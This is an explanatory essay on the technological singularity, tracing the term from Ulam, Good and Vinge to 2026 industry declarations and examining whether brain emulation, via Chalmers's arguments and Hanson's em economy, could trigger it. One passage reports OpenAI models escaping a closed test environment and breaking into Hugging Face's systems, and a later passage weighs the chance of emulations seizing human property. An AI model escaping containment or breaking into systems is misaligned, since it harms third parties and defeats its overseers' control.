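# The technological singularity, and whether brain emulation could trigger it

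## What "singularity" means

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology produces an intelligence greater than any human's, after which progress becomes too fast for people to follow. In most accounts, the new intelligence also improves its own design or that of its successors, and each improvement helps produce the next. People who expect a singularity mostly point to one of two triggers. One is artificial intelligence (AI) that becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The other is brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program that its operators could then speed up, copy or edit. Sceptics argue that neither would set off runaway progress, and some doubt that such progress is possible at all.

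Part of the disagreement about the singularity is over the word itself, which writers have used for several claims since 1958. A good argument for one of these claims may not support another. Prominent people at AI companies began to announce in 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and whether they were right depended a good deal on which claim they meant.

### The history of the word

The earliest known use comes from an obituary. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found game theory and modern computing, died in 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The words are Ulam's paraphrase. He gives no date for the conversation,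 and the sentence follows a passage about von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. Nothing in it concerns machines that think. (Mathematicians also use "essential singularity" as a technical term, for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it comes arbitrarily close to every value. Both men knew the term, but whether they meant the echo is anybody's guess.)

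The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism behind the singularity without using the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, though most later writers date the article to 1965) imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He predicted an "intelligence explosion" as such machines designed their successors. He wanted this to happen soon, and wrote in his opening sentence that the survival of man depended on it.

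Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" to the mechanism. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is his short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, though Vinge later recalled first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In *Omni* he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole, and wrote that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. He was complaining partly as a novelist. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

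Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence would cause the singularity. These entities would speed up progress, and Vinge saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. He listed four ways to get there: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The list does not mention brain emulation by name. Vinge also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who he thought had been thinking of ordinary progress, only faster. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, faster progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

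The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a general audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Extrapolating from long-term trends in technology, especially computing power, he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, which he pictures as a merging of human and machine intelligence, in 2045. He stood by both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers noted that Kurzweil's timetable relied on an estimate of when engineers would be able to emulate an entire human brain, and that most neuroscientists seemed to find the estimate too optimistic. Brain emulation has therefore been part of the popular version of the idea for two decades.

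### Three schools under one name

By the mid-2000s, the word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, tried to sort them. In a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he helped found, he divided believers in a singularity into three schools. He attributed to each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

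He named Kurzweil's school "accelerating change". Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people are wrong to expect the future to change only about as much as their own past did. The strong claim adds that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

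Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school "event horizon". It holds that human brains have produced every technology so far, and that if technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. Its strong form holds that the world after superhuman intelligence would be absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do. For example, to know where Deep Blue (the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997) would move, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue.

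The "intelligence explosion" school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, starts from the idea that intelligence produces technology. Technology that improves intelligence therefore creates a feedback loop. The loop doesn't require AI, since people with computers wired into their brains would probably use their extra intelligence to design better implants. The strong claim is that this loop can behave like a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, improvements keep multiplying, at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and produce minds vastly more powerful than any human's before the process reaches physical limits.

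Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because the forecaster is predicting what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress should outpace Moore's law once faster minds do the research.

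He did not work out the remaining clash, between the event horizon and intelligence explosion claims, which looks milder. If the future is literally "absolutely unpredictable", nobody can forecast that intelligence will rise quickly and stop only at physical limits. But someone who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict, quite safely, that Deep Blue will win. In the same way, we can know something about where a superior mind's choices will lead without knowing what those choices will be. Of the three strong claims, Vinge's therefore seems the hardest to defend as Yudkowsky stated it.

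Yudkowsky also wanted each definition to come with premises and a conclusion. The Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, had defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He asked what followed from that, apart from the definition itself. He was even more critical of a vague fourth use, which he named "apocalyptism", in which something enormous but unspecified is about to happen. Discussion on LessWrong, the online forum he founded, is mostly about the intelligence explosion.

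### The mathematics behind the metaphor

In mathematics, a singularity in the relevant sense is a point at which a function stops having a finite value. The standard example is 1/x, which grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero and is undefined at zero. Exponential growth has no such point. A quantity that doubles every two years is 32 times larger after ten years and about a thousand times larger after twenty, but it remains finite at every later date. Moore's law could therefore continue for ever without reaching a singularity of this kind.

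Growth of another kind does reach one. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out the argument, and Chalmers calls the result a "speed explosion". Suppose that human-level AI systems design computer processors, and that each doubling of processor speed takes them two years of work as they experience time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then move onto the faster processors, think twice as fast, and get through the next two years of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on:

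2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

After n cycles, 4 − 2²⁻ⁿ years have passed and the designers run at 2ⁿ times their original speed. Their speed at the end of a cycle, at time t, is therefore 4/(4 − t). This function has the same form as 1/x, but its singularity is at the end of year four. At three years and nine months, the designers run 16 times as fast as at the start, compared with 3.7 times if their speed had simply doubled every two years. They pass 1,000 times their original speed about 34 hours before the end of year four.

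Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion, since either could in principle happen without the other. But the two combine well. If each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and this can go on indefinitely, then infinitely many generations fit into four years, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, because the easy improvements are made first, the designers' extra speed would exactly cancel the extra difficulty. Every cycle would last two calendar years, and growth would be exponential, with no singularity. If the work per doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time, the doublings still add up to a finite number of years. A good part of the dispute over the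 singularity is about whether researchers would become faster or cleverer quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of their research, which is an empirical question.

Physics rules out the infinity in any case. Chalmers points out that relativity and quantum mechanics both prevent it, and that a finite supply of energy would prevent it even in a classical universe. The sixtieth cycle of the series would last about a tenth of a billionth of a second, in which light travels roughly three centimetres. The designers would have to finish a new design, build the processor and move onto it before a signal could cross a desk. Quantum mechanics also limits how many distinct states a system with a given amount of energy can pass through in a second, and so how many steps of computation it can perform. But Chalmers argues that human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near these limits, so speed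 and intelligence could go far beyond the human range before the limits slow their growth. He finds the borrowed name "not altogether inappropriate" for such an increase.

### The sense used from here on

Chalmers orders the uses of the word from loose to strict. In the loose sense, a singularity is any ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is the point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. He prefers a moderate "core" sense, in which a singularity is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism. It need not come with a speed explosion, and neither speed nor intelligence need become infinite.

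He also defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI", or human-level AI, is an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+", or greater-than-human intelligence, is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. An emulated human brain would count as human-level AI, though nobody would have designed its intelligence.

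The scale assumes that intelligence is one thing and can be compared across very different systems, which critics of the singularity idea dispute. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by what a system does or would do, so a machine with no inner experience can still be superintelligent. He does not count speed, so a human-equivalent mind that runs a thousand times faster is not more intelligent for that reason alone. Vinge made a similar distinction when he called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a thousand years of a speeded-up dog's life would add up to one human insight.

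Chalmers argues that human-level AI will come "before long", by which he means within centuries, and that each further step will follow "soon after", by which he means within decades. Many enthusiasts would say years or days, but his argument doesn't depend on those shorter timelines.

From here on, "the singularity" means the emergence of greater-than-human intelligence, usually followed by rapid further gains. This is closer to Vinge's event than to Chalmers's core sense. "Intelligence explosion" means the rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. The distinction matters for brain emulation because someone could accept that an improved emulation would be more intelligent than any human but deny that it could design something better than itself.

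### The dated forecasts

People who believed in the singularity often predicted when it would come, and enough time has passed to check some of the dates. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced four predictions by Good. Chalmers collected several later predictions.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Standing in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
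| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain in 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2" (about 1972 to 1989) | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | Explosive development in science, begun by machines, in 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Missed |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
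| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open for four more years |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The singularity by 2021 | Missed, and withdrawn long before |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity in 2045 | Both open |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI more likely than not before 2100, but a surprise before about 2040 | Open |

In 1959, Good's central guess was that the machine was 20 years away. His central guess was 16 years in 1962 and 24 years in 1970. In 1962 he also estimated that the machine would cost about 500 million dollars, with a factor of ten either way.

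His misses should not count against everyone in the field. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27 per cent expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. The largest group has not been wrong so far. Muehlhauser also found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in one widely used collection came from just three groups, one of them a tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s. Because people in such groups read one another's work, the similarity of their dates is weaker evidence than it looks.

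The later forecasters mostly reasoned from hardware. Vinge based his window largely on the steady improvement of computers, but he acknowledged how uncertain the computing power required was. At a 1992 workshop, one minority had put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another suspected that the factor was closer to ten billion. Vinge wrote that if the singularity failed to happen, hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain it, and no machine would ever wake up. By 2010 Chalmers thought the hardware trend was a poor guide in either direction, because the bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

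Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 and Vinge's of 2030 are the ones to watch, but they will be hard to score. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, said he believed artificial general intelligence, roughly what this report calls human-level AI, had in effect already been achieved. Others disagreed, and bolder claims followed over the next few months.

### The declarations of 2026

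In *AI singularity explained*, a July 2026 article for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, Harsh Shivam compared the year's statements about the singularity and concluded that the speakers used the same vocabulary but held different positions.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was the most careful of them. On 20 May he said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity", meaning that it was near but had not yet happened. He described the progress of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) as a dress rehearsal.

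On 22 July Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X. Three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He called it the moment that he and his colleagues used to talk about at lunch without being serious. ABC News took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. Altman had been more guarded in writing. Shivam recalls that his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving AI systems, including their own successors) and explicitly distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with full autonomy. Altman has also described the change as one continuing exponential with no decisive tipping point, and an exponential curve has no singularity in the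 mathematical sense.

The timing affected the reception. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The longest statement came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. Clark (2026), in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, told economists and bankers that the year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. He quoted Vinge's 1993 definition, but described the singularity more loosely as AI systems drastically raising the pace of scientific and technical progress until people struggle to keep up. As evidence, he said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's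 first four years. He also cited AI systems' proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had used AI to design from scratch, and laboratory equipment that AI systems increasingly operate by themselves. He asked the audience to expect science as a whole to speed up in the coming years. Clark described himself as both a narrator of these events and one of the people behind them.

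Researchers had responded to Altman in July, in comments to Business Insider that Shivam reports. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said he did not think the threshold had been met and doubted that Altman thought so either. He pointed out that a month earlier Altman had given March 2028 as the date by which AI could be taking on a "significant fraction" of his company's research. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more ambivalent. He saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, held back because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. But he also returned to the black hole comparison, remarking that someone falling into one may have no way to tell from inside when the crossing happens. The economist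 Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems do not want anything and that any purpose they show comes from the people who set their objectives. Only the author James Barrat agreed with Altman, citing the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that AI had already escaped human control.

Agrawal's objection seems to fail, because neither Good's mechanism nor Chalmers's core sense requires a machine with wishes of its own. A system that designs better systems because its owners told it to would satisfy both. Russell's objection is harder to answer. In the sense used here, a singularity needs an intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human, and an intelligence explosion needs systems that do the work of designing their successors. Clark's examples come from particular fields, and in Altman's own careful account the loop is still larval. Clark has a much better case on the loose sense, and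 events can test his forecast about the pace of science. Much of the disagreement is about whether to name a process at its first signs or only once it has crossed a threshold. Bostrom's remark counts against confidence on either side, because if nobody can identify the crossing from inside, nobody can be sure whether it has happened.

### Emulation and simulation

All these declarations concerned AI that companies train on data. Brain emulation is a different route, and explaining it requires a few terms. A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and fires an electrical pulse when they add up to enough. The pulse acts on other neurons at junctions called synapses, making them more or less likely to fire. Learning works largely by changing the strength of these synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Like a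 wiring diagram, it is static, and knowing which cells connect is not enough alone to work out how strongly each one acts on the next or how the signals unfold in time.

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal causal processes behind it, at some chosen level of detail. Chalmers takes the term from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) and explains it as a close simulation of the brain's internal processes, in enough detail to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour. Computer scientists often use "simulation" alone for a model that need only imitate the outward results, by any method.

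Suppose a woman keeps a diary for forty years, and after her death an engineer trains a language model on it. (A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text will continue.) The model may well write new entries that her children take for hers. It would still be a simulation, because no part of it corresponds to any neuron in her brain, and it produces her turns of phrase by a process unrelated to hers. For anything the diary doesn't cover, such as a face she could recognise or a mathematical problem she could have solved but never tried, the model has only other people's writing to go on. An emulation would be built from her brain instead. If it was accurate enough, it would recognise the face and have a fair chance of solving the problem, because it would include the connections that gave her those abilities, whether or not she ever wrote about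 them.

The word "approximate" in Chalmers's definition means that an emulation needs only the level of detail that the person's behaviour depends on. Neuroscientists do not agree on what that level is, but the emulation does not have to track every molecule. It also does not have to predict exactly what the original person would have said on a particular day, which even that person could not have predicted.

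Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so a simulation that did everything an emulation can do would be just as intelligent, and a trained AI system that resembles no brain can pass the same tests. Emulation differs in how it is built, because it copies an intelligence that already works. Its builders could in principle do this without understanding why it works, whereas anyone training or programming a human-level AI has to find methods that produce intelligence.

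## The case that brain emulation would trigger a singularity

Emulation is attractive as a first step towards a singularity mainly because nobody would have to discover the principles of thought beforehand. Chalmers used the possibility of emulation to argue that human-level AI will come. But he pointed out that copying a brain, however well, does not obviously lead to anything more intelligent than a brain. The case that emulation would trigger a singularity depends on how well he and others deal with that problem.

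### From a brain to human-level AI

Chalmers argues for superintelligence in three stages, one for each of his levels of machine intelligence. His emulation argument supports the first stage, the arrival of human-level AI:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

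A "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. "Before long" again means within centuries.

By "machine", Chalmers means a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine in this sense, and biology gives no sign that the brain is different. Someone who rejects the premise has to hold that something non-mechanical affects what the brain does, and that no artificial process could reproduce its influence. (He is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness himself, but sees little evidence for one as strong as that.)

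He gives two arguments for the second premise. The first is that computers can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and a close enough simulation of a machine's microphysics emulates the machine. This doesn't establish when brain emulation will happen, since simulating every particle in a brain could take more computing power than anybody will ever build. The claim that it will happen "before long" therefore depends on his second argument, that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems.

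In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers thought it more than likely that by the end of this century scientists would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity (how the connections change with experience) very well. He allowed a second century for whatever else inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout matters to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and was a little sceptical of Sandberg and Bostrom's suggestion that decades might be enough.

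The third premise is almost true by definition. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, so an accurate emulation of an average person is as intelligent as that person.

Chalmers's second argument for human-level AI was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so human engineers should be able to do it faster. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman objected that our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolves only by an extraordinary fluke, anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where the fluke happened. Chalmers still took the evolutionary argument seriously but decided that emulation should play "the primary role". Bostrom and Shulman's objection doesn't affect the emulation argument, which starts from brains that already exist.

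### Why a better copy is not a cleverer one

The second stage, from human-level AI to greater-than-human intelligence, is harder. Chalmers relies here on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Machine learning looks extendible. If a learning algorithm produces a system as intelligent as a person, a better algorithm or more training will probably produce a more intelligent one soon afterwards. Ordinary reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent.

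Once an emulation reproduces everything in a brain that matters to its owner's thinking, better scanning and modelling will not make it more intelligent than its owner, just as a better recording of a mediocre pianist does not improve the performance. Chalmers concludes that emulation will not be enough on its own and that some other path has to supplement it. In a talk reported by The New Atlantis, he said that brain emulation is not an extendible method, and named simulated evolution as the most plausible way to get an intelligence that amplifies itself.

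He thinks emulation could still help in several ways. Emulated researchers on faster hardware, or in large groups, might find an extendible method much sooner than people would. Programmers might modify emulations to make them more intelligent. Or experiments on simulated brains might teach scientists so much about how cognition works that they could build something better. So Chalmers does not need human-level AI to come from an extendible method. It is enough if whatever method produces it soon leads to an extendible one. With this repair, the full argument from emulation to superintelligence runs as follows:

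1. The human brain is a machine, and people will be able to emulate it within centuries.
2. An emulation of it would be human-level AI.
3. Within decades, emulations would lead to an extendible method, because they would speed up the search for one, or programmers could modify them, or they would reveal how cognition works.
4. Extending that method would produce greater-than-human intelligence.
5. Each generation of these systems could design a significantly more intelligent one, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.
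6. So, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence.

The fifth step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His argument depends on that thesis whatever the trigger. The third step is specific to emulation. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit, and Chalmers replied that a small, finite extension is enough. The method only has to produce systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, which can then look for new methods themselves. The extension needed would be small if the first person scanned were already among the most intelligent alive.

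But two of the three supports for this step undermine the original attraction of emulation, which is that it might come early because builders can copy a brain without understanding it. To make a brain more intelligent, they would need some understanding of it or a great deal of trial and error, and they would need to understand a simulation to draw general lessons from it. If they can emulate brains only because they skipped that work, they will have a running human mind and little idea which parts to change. A copy that they can pause, restore and experiment on should help them a lot, but nobody knows how quickly.

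Emulated researchers would avoid this difficulty. They would only have to be good at AI research, provided that a shortage of researchers or time was holding that research back. But the systems that became superintelligent might then have nothing to do with brains. Emulation would trigger the singularity only by speeding up the invention of another kind of AI, and if people invented that kind first, they wouldn't need emulation.

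### Moravec, Kurzweil and the Oxford roadmap

The essay *Pattern Identity* retells a scene from *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. A robot surgeon opens a patient's skull and places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimetres of tissue and build a three-dimensional chemical map. The surgeon then writes a program that simulates this layer, checks it against the living tissue, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the program has taken over the whole mind.

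Yet Moravec did not expect machines to become intelligent this way. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* he called the direct imitation of nervous systems very slow, partly because examining working brains is tedious, though he acknowledged that new instruments might change that. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994), he instead expected robots to develop roughly as animals evolved. As computers became more powerful over half a century, robots would go from the abilities of simple invertebrates to those of reptiles, and then learn as mammals do. Emulation in his scheme seems to be more a way for people to keep up with intelligent machines than a way to make them.

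Kurzweil puts more emphasis on understanding the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* he proposes to reverse-engineer it by scanning it in ever finer detail, working out what the circuits in each region do, and building AI on the same principles. He treats uploading a particular person as a separate and harder project, because it has to capture the details that make that person who they are. Reverse-engineering largely avoids the problem of extendibility, since engineers who know what a circuit does can try to build a bigger or better one. But unlike copying a brain, it requires scientists to understand the brain's methods well enough to reproduce them in another form, and the possibility of copying a brain without that understanding is no reason to expect the understanding soon.

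The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom has the narrower aim of identifying the technologies that emulation requires, the main uncertainties, and the experiments that would reduce them. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007 that deliberately left aside the social, economic and philosophical consequences of emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had one advantage over AI as a goal, because people could say fairly clearly what success would be, whereas nobody could measure how far away AI was. They also gave reasons to care about emulation that are unrelated to a singularity, such as its use as a test bed for neuroscience and for making back-up copies of people.

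Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish several degrees of success in brain emulation. One is an emulation with the full range of human behaviour and learning that doesn't resemble anyone in particular. Another keeps most of the memories and skills of a specific person. A third can fill a social role, for example by doing every task in a job that normally needs a human. The first kind would be enough for Chalmers, since it would already be human-level AI. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact could be immense, but that impact depends on emulations that can do people's jobs.

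### Hanson's economy of copies

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, has worked out that impact in more detail than anyone. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compared emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding how it works. Hanson supposed that designing human-level AI from scratch would be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt, and that powerful enough computers and good models of the brain's smallest working parts would come first. The first emulations, or "uploads", would then arrive in an economy that still ran on human labour, where they could earn a lot of money for whoever funded them.

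The rest follows mostly from copying. In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay an uploaded contract lawyer for a copy of her. She may well agree if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow money to buy its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She and her copies can keep accepting such offers until the wage for contract lawyers falls to about the lowest that any one such upload will accept. There are then more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of the same woman, and many of the original lawyers are out of work. Most uploads might refuse to copy themselves on these terms, but a few willing ones would be enough to produce this result. Since copies share the values of the original, the population would soon consist largely of people who value life even when it is hard.

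Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, extended the scenario to a whole society ("em" is his word for an emulation). He explained to Gizmodo what the wage for any type of job would fall to, which in symbols is:

wage = h + T/N + p

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, N is the number of trained copies, and p is the extra payment needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training an em as an accountant costs a million dollars and a million copies then go to work, training adds one dollar to the cost of each copy. If p is also small, the wage is close to h, which falls with the price of computers.

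Hanson thinks almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once there are scans of 1,000 competing humans and about 1,000 useful small changes, or "tweaks", to make to their minds. An em at the top of that range would have three-quarters of its income to spare. According to a review on the blog Bayesian Investor (2016), it is unclear whether "near subsistence" means 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent, though Hanson seems to hint at the former.

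Either way, ordinary humans could not compete. In a summary for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson wrote that all humans would have to retire quickly, though collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. In his scenario, most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans, would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and would last only a few hours before they ended or retired. He assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. That assumption looked safer in 2016 than it does in 2026.

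### How an economy could double in a month

Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives one estimate of the growth rate. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. After the invention of agriculture, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as the farming population did. If another jump of similar size occurred, he wrote, the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a week and a month. The article's own figures give a somewhat longer range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

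Hanson accepts that two past jumps are limited evidence. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the printed opening of the article was a bit too bold and that his last draft had said only that such a discontinuity "may" follow. In the book he calls the historical pattern a weak clue and adds a second, which his fellow economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a review for Econlib (2016). A 3D printer of the time could print half of its own parts in about three days. If the other half took equally long, the printer could copy itself in a week, and if it took ten times as long, in five weeks. Hanson settled on a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book, a rate at which an economy grows about 4,000-fold in a year.

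Companies can build machines quickly, but it takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker, so companies that keep adding machines soon run short of people to use them. The IEEE Spectrum article gives wages as about two-thirds of income in rich countries. In a common textbook model with that share, doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26 per cent, whereas doubling both doubles output. If factories can make workers as fast as they make machines, the economy can keep doubling both, as fast as the factories can reproduce themselves and everything else in it. Hanson adds that computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, so workers who run on computers would get cheaper too. He does not rely on ems thinking quickly, and in *The Age of Em* he calls it a myth that faster thinking would increase growth by much.

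Earlier machines did not set off growth of this kind because each took over only some tasks and often made the remaining ones more valuable. The car lowered the wages of saddle makers but raised those of machinists and designers. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson pictures human jobs as land and machine abilities as a slowly rising sea. Emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, so the sea would reach a wide plateau, where a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once.

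In Hanson's forecast, the economy would double every month even if every em were exactly as intelligent as the person it came from. The forecast therefore avoids the two most doubtful parts of Chalmers's argument, the move to an extendible method and the proportionality thesis. Hanson calls the change a singularity because it would be an overwhelming break with past trends, but in the sense used here, a singularity requires something more intelligent than any human. Chalmers lists him among the mild sceptics about an intelligence explosion.

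The two accounts are still largely compatible. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the upload era would end when human-level AI became cheap enough to compete, or when people learned enough about the brain's overall organisation to modify it substantially. He said he found it particularly hard to see past that point. Chalmers expects emulation to bring about similar developments. An economy thousands of times larger than today's, with research staff it could copy at will, would presumably reach them sooner in calendar time.

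### Criticisms of the scenario

In his Econlib review, Caplan calls the rapid doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argues that real economies have hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning laws, natural resources and good locations, and that if ems are bad at any crucial task, humans will have to do it at their usual speed. He would be amazed if an em economy even doubled the world's annual growth rate. He also thinks that a claim this fantastic starts with a probability near zero, and that a couple of flimsy arguments can't raise it much. This last argument doesn't seem decisive, because people could have used it to dismiss the Industrial Revolution in advance.

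The bottlenecks are a more serious problem, because Hanson's mechanism works only if the economy can reproduce nearly everything it needs. If one essential input stays fixed, it will limit growth just as the supply of workers does now. As for the political obstacles, Hanson argued in 1994 that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would allow uploads, and a ban elsewhere would only delay the transition. Caplan expects this reply and points out that even the most welcoming governments have many rules.

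Hanson's case is weaker on the physical obstacles. When a reader asked in the comments on the Econlib review what ems would produce, Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what they needed to subsist, such as computers, energy, cooling and communication. This means fewer things could run out, but it doesn't show that power stations and chip factories could double every month.

Caplan also objects that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and that most of Hanson's detailed picture of em society would then be wrong. Hanson had already raised this possibility in IEEE Spectrum, where he imagined trillions of copies of a few very docile minds. Docile workers can build factories as well as anyone, so the objection bears much more on Hanson's account of ems' daily life than on the growth rate.

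Their dispute over human safety is also partly about speed. Hanson thinks ems would leave humans their property, just as societies today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because doing so would threaten the laws and markets everyone relies on. Caplan replies in Econlib that ems would live through millennia in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance per year would be around 40 per cent. This calculation assumes the same risk in every generation, though institutions that have survived fifty generations are probably sturdier than that implies. Caplan doesn't expect ems to seize human property, because he thinks people would select them for docility.

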